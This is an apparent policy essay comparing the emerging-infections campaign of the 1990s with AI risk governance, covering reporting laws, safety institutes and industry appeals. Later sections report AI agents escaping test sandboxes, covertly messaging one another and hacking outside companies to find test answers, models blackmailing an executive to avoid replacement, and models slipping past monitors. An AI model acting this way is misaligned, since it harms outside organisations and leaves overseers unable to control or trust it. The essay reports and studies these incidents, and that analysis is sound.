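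A clear cause and an available remedy did more to determine the government's response. Investigators traced the *E. coli* to one chain's hamburgers within weeks, so the authorities knew whom to regulate. In New York and at Fort Dix, officials could use an appropriation to buy drugs or a vaccine. Resistance also had a remedy, but Congress can't easily buy it because it required millions of doctors and patients to show restraint.

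Large numbers of deaths eventually had an effect, since AIDS came to receive far more money than anything else in this group. But that took years and required patients to organise. These conclusions rest on about ten cases, most of them well known because they drew attention. The comparison leaves out outbreaks that killed people but drew no attention, so it may somewhat overstate the importance of novelty.

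### What would settle the question

King's study is the fullest account of the campaign's ideas, but he writes that how and why they had such widespread appeal is "beyond the scope of this paper". He describes linking emerging infections to American security and trade as one prominent strategy. This is a plausible explanation for their appeal in the later 1990s, but CDC's plan and its first budget line came before most of the security documents.

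Budget archives would provide the best evidence. Each autumn CDC sends its requests to the health department and the White House budget office, which cut them before the president's budget goes to Congress. If CDC asked for a surveillance programme in late 1992 and the budget office refused, then approved much the same request a year later, the outbreaks of 1993 probably made the difference. If the request changed after the IOM's report, and the budget office approved it without mentioning any outbreak, the report deserves more of the credit.

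A second test would compare states. Shortly before the federal grants began, a survey recorded how many people in each state health department worked on surveillance. Washington, Wisconsin and New Mexico then had serious outbreaks in 1993, while many similar states did not. Researchers could check whether the affected states added staff from their own budgets sooner than the others. They could also compare countries that had a frightening outbreak but no equivalent of the IOM's report. Neither test would isolate the effect of AIDS, which was present everywhere, but both would help separate the effect of the later outbreaks from that of the campaign.

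### With outbreaks, without them, and after near misses

Several parts of the campaign worked before any new outbreak. Lederberg and Morse established the category in 1989, and before January 1993 the IOM had written its report and CDC had begun to plan. These steps cost little money, and hardly anyone had a reason to oppose them. But they depended on AIDS having already shown that the danger was real, and Krause's failure in 1981 suggests that they might have failed without it.

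Governments approved large budgets and binding rules only after people had died. The main surveillance grants followed the outbreaks of 1993, the much larger sums for preparedness followed the anthrax letters, and new international regulations followed SARS. A few deaths could be enough if they were sudden, had an obvious cause and the victims were American.

A near miss was enough to bring publicity and modest rules, such as those for monkey importers. It was probably enough for the security argument too. Plague in Surat and Ebola in Kikwit were disasters for the people who lived there but near misses for Washington. They helped to produce a presidential directive that gave CDC new powers but specified no funding. Swine flu is the exception among near misses, since Congress funded a national programme after a single death. In that case, officials had a vaccine that factories could make and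 a deadline for ordering it.

Earlier deaths explain why even the near misses alarmed experts. The flu outbreak at Fort Dix reminded them of the 1918 pandemic, and the virus found at Reston was related to one that had killed almost nine in ten of its known victims in Zaire in 1976. Without those precedents, Fort Dix would have seemed a minor outbreak at an army base, and Reston a business loss for an animal dealer.

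## Reports, institutes and reporting rules for AI risk

AI has never caused anything comparable to the influenza of 1918, so people who warn of an AI catastrophe have to draw on precedents from other fields. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable systems. Akash Wasil's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* mentions that politicians signed too, including Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's minister of digital affairs.

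### From a statement to a report

The Statement on AI Risk is the closest AI counterpart to the term "emerging viruses". It gave a common cause to specialists in AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, who had until then worked mostly apart. As with the definitions of the 1990s, the wording was loose enough for people who disagreed about much else to accept. But the signatories did not ask any particular body to do anything.

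Governments still moved quickly. In the autumn of 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union accepted that the most advanced models might do catastrophic harm. The earlier statement probably deserves only part of the credit. The British government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on such models in April 2023, before the statement came out, and Wasil dates the surge in policymakers' interest to the release of ChatGPT. AIDS had made officials listen to Lederberg, but they listened to warnings about AI because a product worked surprisingly well, and such a product attracts people who want more of it as well as people who fear it.

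The countries at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, the nearest equivalent of the IOM's 1992 report. Bengio chairs it, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel. The IOM's committee was far smaller and wrote for one country. Both reports group the dangers by cause, without predicting which disaster will come next. The AI report's categories are malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on society as a whole.

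Officials found the IOM's report useful largely because it set out what CDC, NIH and other agencies should do. Bengio and his colleagues have no mandate to recommend policies. Their report presents the evidence and describes a dilemma that David Sencer also faced over swine flu in 1976: a government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, and one that waits for proof may act too late. Officials can quote the report on the size of the danger, but it contains no funding requests for them to copy into a budget. It also lost some authority in the United States, home to most of the leading developers, which backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

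AI also changes too fast for this kind of report. Lederberg's committee could take years over its work because hantaviruses hardly changed in the meantime. Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so he has an interest in the claim, but few people now dispute it. Bengio's team has responded by publishing its report yearly, with shorter updates in between.

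### Safety becomes security

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, crime and the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But CAISI kept testing models for much the same dangers as before, under voluntary agreements with AI companies.

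The campaigners of the 1990s also appealed to security, but they did so to win new powers, such as a clearer mandate for CDC to work abroad. The change at CAISI looks more defensive. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and an institute with "safety" in its title was an obvious target. The new name may have saved the institute, which would be an achievement, but the institute gained little money from it.

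| Budget | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CDC, first budget line for emerging infections | 1994 | $1 million |
| US health department, emerging infections | 1999 | $79 million |
| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | 2024 | Up to $10 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2025–26 | About £66 million (nearly $90 million) |
| CDC, emerging and zoonotic infections | 2026 | $781 million |

Congress set the same $10 million ceiling for CAISI in 2026, so Britain spends roughly nine times as much on its institute as the United States does. The $79 million that the American government spent on emerging infections in 1999, before the anthrax letters, would be about $155 million today, some fifteen times what Congress now allows CAISI. That ratio exaggerates the gap somewhat, because AI companies test their own models at their own expense and the defence and intelligence agencies do not publish what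 they spend on AI risk. Still, the AI institutes are small, and they depend on companies for access to the models they are supposed to examine.

The security argument also gives officials a reason to want more AI, sooner, because AI is a source of military and economic power as well as a danger. The argument never had this effect on disease. When American officials wanted Kenya or Peru to get better at detecting infections, success there had no downside for the United States. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for slower AI development but considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Cooperation is still possible, and in the same essay he applauds steps that the White House took in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

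### Who has to report what

Incident reporting, the duty or practice of telling an authority about failures and near misses, is the nearest thing AI has to disease surveillance. In the United States, states impose the duty. California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares both laws with the European Union's code of practice for developers. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the New York law's starting date and California's ordinary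 reporting deadline.

| Rule | Starts | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | 2007 | Countries | Notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event |
| EU code of practice | 2025 | Developers who sign it | Report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, and serious cybersecurity breaches within 5 |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury |
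| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers | Report within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Large developers | Undergo an independent audit each year from 2028 |

Among the AI rules, only California's emergency reporting deadline is as short as WHO's, but governments wrote all of the rules without waiting for an AI disaster. In that respect AI policy is ahead of infectious disease policy, since countries agreed to the broader health regulations only after SARS.

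The weakness of these rules is that AI developers report on themselves. Like most disease surveillance, the California and New York laws are passive, meaning the state waits for reports. But in medicine the patient, doctor, laboratory and health department are separate parties, and a doctor who reports a case of measles loses nothing by it. An AI developer notices the problem, investigates it, decides whether it counts as an incident, and could then lose customers or face lawsuits for reporting it. Its position is closer to that of a government deciding whether to tell WHO about cholera. To reduce this deterrent, the European code includes the principle that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

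Audits like those Illinois requires are a partial remedy. They somewhat resemble FoodNet's active surveillance, because an auditor can ask about things a developer chose not to report. But annual audits are infrequent when a company may release several models between them.

There is no agreed definition of a reportable AI incident. A health department can confirm a case of cholera in the laboratory, and doctors in different countries mean the same thing by it. The campaigners of the 1990s could keep "emerging" vague because the diseases they put under it were mostly well defined. In AI, both the broad category and most of the individual cases are vague.

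California's law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and only the fourth covers near misses. The first three require harm to have occurred: theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophe, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

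In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, and they injured nobody. Lawyers could argue for a long time about whether this meets the fourth definition. If it is unclear whether a reporting law covers the best-known near miss of its first year, officials should probably rewrite the definition.

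China's written plans go further. According to Zhang and colleagues, its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases for "mass monitoring and prevention". Official guidance from that September sorts AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follows the same four stages that Chinese authorities use for epidemics: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. China built much of that emergency system after SARS, so this part of its AI policy is based directly on its response to an outbreak.

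But they also find that most Chinese rules deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and only a few deal with catastrophe. They recommend that China require "frontier safety policies", in which a developer commits in advance to test its models for certain dangerous abilities and to take set precautions if a model has them. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, which they consider more important than fire escapes.

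### No health departments

CDC could pass its money for emerging infections to state health departments, which had laboratories, legal powers and long experience handling disease reports, though some were short of staff. The AI laws have no similar network to build on. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. New York is setting up an office within its financial regulator. Neither body started with a laboratory that could check a developer's account of what its model did.

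This difference matters less than it seems, at least for the largest models. A new infection can start in any of thousands of towns, whereas a handful of companies train the most capable AI, and they keep detailed records of what it does. A few dozen inspectors with access to those records could learn more than a thousand people could by waiting for phone calls. The inspectors could also calculate rates, as FoodNet does, because the companies know how often people use each model. This advantage disappears once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because nobody sees most of its uses.

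American companies want one national system. In June 2026, one leading developer published a blueprint under which Congress would copy the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and then bar states from adding their own (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). It would also make CAISI the government's main body for testing advanced models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework with the same title as Amodei's essay, would have Congress override state laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals. It also argues that transparency laws, which Anthropic supported, are no longer enough. Zhang and colleagues note that a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws generally cannot displace them without an act of Congress.

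### Appeals from the people who build it

Many of the people best placed to understand advanced AI work for companies that sell it, whereas the scientists who warned about emerging infections did not make viruses for sale. In 2026, the most prominent requests for government action on AI came from people at these companies.

On 28 July, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models and including Amodei. The number soon passed 1,200. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the letter asked Washington to back international work on tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

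This request is modest because the signatories asked for tools to slow AI development without saying when anyone should use them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to have ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary. That may be why employers could accept the request. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI itself said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The IOM's committee made a similar request when it asked for "surge" vaccine production capacity before anyone knew which vaccine the country would need.

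Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the escape of OpenAI's agents was a warning even though "no one was hurt". He proposed placing outside evaluators in every leading company, then setting joint limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally reaching an agreement that included authoritarian governments. The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

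His second essay, of 30 November, listed measures that Congress could turn into a bill. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. They would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. The government could also block training or release. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI's leaders published a call for shared limits, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British proposal for a global pact.

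In Kingdon's terms, Amodei had a proposal ready, which Richard Krause lacked in 1981. The proposal compares well in precision with the IOM's 1992 list but is much more demanding. The IOM mostly asked agencies to do more of what they already did, and hardly anyone lost by it, whereas Amodei wants to delay some of the most valuable companies in the world.

He has had less success so far. VandeHei and Allen found that Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after the first essay, though that is a short time for Congress. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Part of the trouble is that he leads an AI company. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October, lawmakers and White House officials had come to see AI's leaders as a serious political liability. Lederberg could advise nine presidents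 partly because he led a university and had nothing to sell them.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Audits and risk assessments cost about the same however many products or customers a company has, so he argues that big labs can afford these "fixed costs" but businesses that make small custom models can't.

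VandeHei and Allen report AI safety advocates' reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when people can download them and remove their safeguards. This is true, but advocates who make this argument concede that small developers would bear the cost of regulation. Another reply is that the law can exempt small developers. The New York act applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California's main duties have the same threshold. If Congress copied it, the startups Sacks worries about would have to do little to comply. However, this reply fits poorly with the first, because exempting small companies answers the charge of regulatory capture but does not reduce the danger from small models.

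*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports another objection Sacks made in September, that companies that want to slow down do not need the government's permission. But a company that slows down alone may lose the lead to a less careful rival, and companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

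Anthropic has taken some small steps on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. These delays cost money, so they are better evidence of sincerity than an essay. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose.

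Criticism also came from people who favour regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. The journalist Timothy Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

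The best evidence for their concern is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers and that *Politico* published in October. Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. He thought Anthropic's bill might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Gold (2026) describes a company on the defensive in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, and Stanciuc (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised to revise the text in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

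The charge of capture has some merit, but the leaked bill suggests the opposite danger to the one Sacks fears. Companies that help write the rules may make them too easy to follow, rather than so strict that only the largest companies can comply. The campaign for emerging infections had a milder form of this problem, because a vaccine manufacturer helped pay for the 1992 report. But few of the committee's requests affected that manufacturer's business, whereas almost every line of a law on frontier AI affects the companies asking for it.

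### Disagreement among experts

The IOM's committee was unanimous, but experts on AI disagree about whether the central danger exists. In 2026, Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not see the cause for concern, and the computer scientist Mark Riedl spoke of a "hype train". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues instead that Anthropic understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them.

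In the largest survey, conducted in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5 percent, but depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or more. The answers are three years old, and some respondents have surely changed their minds. Still, the disagreement is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because nobody in 1976 would have ignored a 5 percent chance of a pandemic like that of 1918. The calculation that made swine flu vaccination a reasonable bet required only a much smaller chance of a much milder pandemic.

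Virologists who disagreed about swine flu could at least compare it with the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968. AI researchers have no such record to draw on, so a politician who hears one expert put the risk at 1 percent and another at 50 percent has no obvious way to tell who is closer, and may be tempted to choose the expert who recommends the cheaper policy.

### Is disease a useful comparison?

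David Manheim, who has researched both biological and AI risks, argued in 2024 that the differences between them are far more compelling than the similarities. People had already based policies on the comparison, such as Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels", which are modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

Manheim argues that AI could do harm in more ways than a germ can. A germ attacks human bodies, which change slowly, have evolved defences and have been studied extensively. AI could harm bodies too, but it could also do harm through computers, power grids, financial markets, courts or elections, few of which evolved or were built to resist it. He adds that the world has hospitals, vaccines, drug companies and a treaty against biological weapons, whereas he estimated that the whole field of AI risk had at most a few thousand people and a few tens of millions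 of dollars a year.

Finally, he compares standards in the two fields. Laboratories know which germs need which precautions, and health workers know what to report and to whom. Scientists who handle germs also have a selfish reason to be careful, because a careless one is likely to be the first to fall ill. AI developers had no settled standards and no body to report to, and their norms favoured speed.

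The third part is now the most out of date. California has an office that receives reports and New York soon will, large developers have to publish their safety frameworks, and over a thousand of their employees have asked for a way to slow down. These changes took about two years, which suggests that standards were missing because the field was new rather than because of a permanent difference between AI and disease. Manheim's first point has held up much better. Nobody can design an equivalent of the stool test or the flu vaccine for AI, because nobody can say in advance which part of society a failure would damage.

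Wasil thinks policymakers can still learn from pandemic preparedness, though he agrees that scientists understand germs far better than AI models, that dangerous biological research takes place in regulated facilities while AI companies like to move fast, and that the threats from AI are more varied. His example is the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created in the White House after Covid. Its job was to make sure the government could prepare for and respond to biological threats, help clarify which agency was responsible for what, run drills and advise the president. He wants an equivalent office for AI, which could also cover threats that no existing agency does. He gives two situations for it to rehearse. In one, a whistleblower reveals a way to make a released model design a biological weapon. In the other, an AI system begins to automate AI research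 and produces successors that existing safeguards can't contain.

Manheim and Wasil disagree less than they appear to. Manheim is writing about the hazard and Wasil about the offices that would deal with it, and an office can decide who handles reports without knowing what will be reported. Manheim allows that the comparison is useful for analysis if people keep its limits in mind. His case is stronger on what happens after a report. Health officials who detect a new virus can isolate patients, trace contacts and order a vaccine. Wasil complains that Biden's order told agencies to test models for dangerous abilities but didn't say what the government should do if it found them. Amodei's proposed power to block training or release would be one answer, although it would come too late for a model that people had already downloaded.

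The office that Wasil took as a model has since been neglected, as surveillance programmes were before it. Congress had given it a permanent place in the White House to protect it from neglect between pandemics, but in 2025 the Trump administration left it with almost no staff.

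## AI incidents and harms compared with outbreaks

Families and state governments now blame AI for deaths. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, have broken into companies' computers without being told to, and criminals have used similar agents to break in deliberately. None of this comes close to a catastrophe. The American outbreaks of 1993 were not catastrophes either, but they helped secure funding for a national surveillance programme.

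### Deaths alleged in lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian brought a similar suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT. By October 2026, OpenAI faced more than a dozen private suits and suits by nine states, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

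It is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With so many people at risk, some would die whatever ChatGPT wrote, and it may have helped others stay alive. But lawyers can often read the whole conversation, so they know more about what happened than most epidemiologists know about a patient's last weeks.

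Legislators and companies acted fairly quickly. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations in November 2025. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. These measures protect vulnerable users but would not stop an AI system from helping someone make a biological weapon, just as the new rules for hamburger meat did not prevent hantavirus infections.

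The lawsuits could also make developers more careful in general. But a company can't pay more than it owns. Character.AI, once valued at over $1 billion, declared bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported, and in early December a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million. That sum would cover only a small part of the victims' losses in a large disaster.

### Agents that left their test environments

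The incidents that came to light in July 2026 are much more relevant to catastrophic risk. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". The agents that escaped during its cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. The incident was international news by the next day, when Fatimah (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* of renewed attention to the risks of advanced AI.

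OpenAI published a longer account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, and it was running with reduced safeguards. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave one another messages and pooled what they had learned. Most already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the test required more, so the break-in did not improve their scores. A few refused to take part, and one called the others' behaviour "clearly unethical".

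OpenAI could have noticed the problem earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal system, but the people who led the repair did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. Stephen Morse had made a similar complaint about SARS, that doctors who saw unusual cases warned nobody. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its models were behind it. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in.

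The announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. The six runs involved three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. This was active surveillance of the kind FoodNet does for food poisoning, and it found cases that passive reporting would have missed.

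Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, they did have access. When they found signs that their targets were real, the oldest of the three models carried on, the second reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic thinks this may mean that more advanced models behave better, but says that three cases are too few to tell.

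Both companies aimed their responses at loss of control. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs. OpenAI paused some of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also found that its model was over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when given the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT, so there is a remedy for at least this kind of failure. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything, though METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published their own investigation the same day.

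### The European and American inquiries

Governments moved more slowly. In September the European Commission said it was investigating an earlier incident, in which thousands of OpenAI's agents had allegedly taken over a German website in May. OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), so the reporting system worked to that extent. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the other break-ins. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated this request as the first real test of the EU's AI Act.

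By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one could begin that month or in January, and that fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. Of the official responses, this one comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. Zhang and colleagues list the four main dangers in the EU's code of practice as loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

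But the AI Act exempts research, and the agents broke out while the companies were testing them. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the companies might still have failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If the exemption applies, it is a serious gap, because companies use their most capable models internally before anyone else can. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in would never have reached the public.

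The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It sent each company a 50-page demand for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC's powers cover unfair or deceptive practices, so it can act against a company that promised more safety than it delivered, but it would probably find it harder to act against one that built a dangerous model and was honest about the danger.

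### AI-assisted cyberattacks

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) adds that the agency saw nothing new in the methods. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. On 5 December, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that such campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

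Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, which is more than seven times the spring rate (Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, November 2026). Experts suspect AI in many of these cases, but a victim usually can't tell whether a person or an AI agent found the weak password. Some of the increase may come from companies looking harder for breaches or reporting them more readily after the summer's news, much as reports of whooping cough rise after a child has died of it.

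Officials mostly responded with warnings and security advice. This was sensible, and better-protected power stations would also be safer from a more dangerous AI system. But officials treated the problem as crime and did not address what the next generation of models will be able to do. The attacks resemble antibiotic resistance because the damage is spread across many victims, the cause of any one case is uncertain, and the remedy depends on millions of people taking more care.

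### Misbehaviour in the laboratory

Researchers have also deliberately provoked dangerous behaviour. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional office where an executive planned to replace them. Models from every developer sometimes acted against their employer, and two models tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in its tests. One agent tried to trick a person into running harmful code, according to Stanciuc's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (2026).

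These are near misses only in a weak sense, because researchers designed the scenarios and nothing outside the experiments was at risk. Sceptics could fairly call the blackmail study contrived. It is harder to call the July incidents contrived, because nobody had set out to test whether agents would attack an outside company. They happened during tests with reduced safeguards but were otherwise accidents.

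Laboratory findings mostly lead to more laboratory work. Researchers train the next model to avoid the behaviour and then test it again, which addresses catastrophic risk on a small scale. This work may also get harder. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the AI Security Institute reported that recent models told to escape weak simulated environments got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier models did. If that continues, fewer near misses in the laboratory could mean either that models are behaving better or that researchers are catching less.

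### Novelty, nearness, cause and remedy

The outbreaks that helped the campaign to make emerging infections a public health priority were mostly new and close to home, with a cause investigators could identify and a remedy officials could order or buy.

| Event | Novelty | Nearness | Clear cause | Available remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths alleged in lawsuits | High in 2024, lower now | High: ordinary families | Disputed in each case | Age limits, help for users in crisis, damages |
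| Agents breaking into other systems | Very high | Low: the victims were organisations | Fairly clear | Isolation and monitoring by developers |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Low: familiar methods | Medium, and higher if infrastructure fails | Usually uncertain | Ordinary security practice |
| Misbehaviour in laboratories | Falls with each study | Very low | Clear, but staged | More training and testing |

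The 1993 hantavirus outbreak frightened people, and the natural response was better general surveillance. No AI incident has yet both frightened people and led naturally to measures that would help against catastrophe. The deaths alleged in lawsuits are the AI harm that most people can imagine happening in their own family, but the obvious remedies have little to do with catastrophe. The break-ins hurt nobody, though the remedies they call for would help against catastrophe.

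The companies also control most of the remedies for the break-ins. Congress could pay for vaccine in 1976 and for laboratory staff in Minnesota in the 1990s. It can't buy better isolation of OpenAI's test environments, though it could pay for inspectors or require the company to improve the isolation. Congress usually finds it easier to spend money than to regulate an industry that doesn't want to be regulated, so even a frightening AI incident may lead it to do less than an outbreak would.

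### Public opinion

Polls taken before and after July 2026 give some idea of whether the disclosures changed opinion. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey, and Pew's questionnaire for the same dates lists a sample of 5,119 (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, that asked a similar question. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of mostly the same people, and the second ended two days before OpenAI's announcement. In May, CBS News (2026) asked about jobs.

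| Dates in 2026 | Source | Adults | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 5,119 | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| 17 February–20 March | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little |
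| 13–15 May | CBS News | 2,064 | Will AI increase, decrease or not affect the number of US jobs? | 65% decrease |
| 16 June–19 July | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 | The same question on regulation | 68% too little |
| 24–28 September | Ortutay and Sanders | 2,140 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

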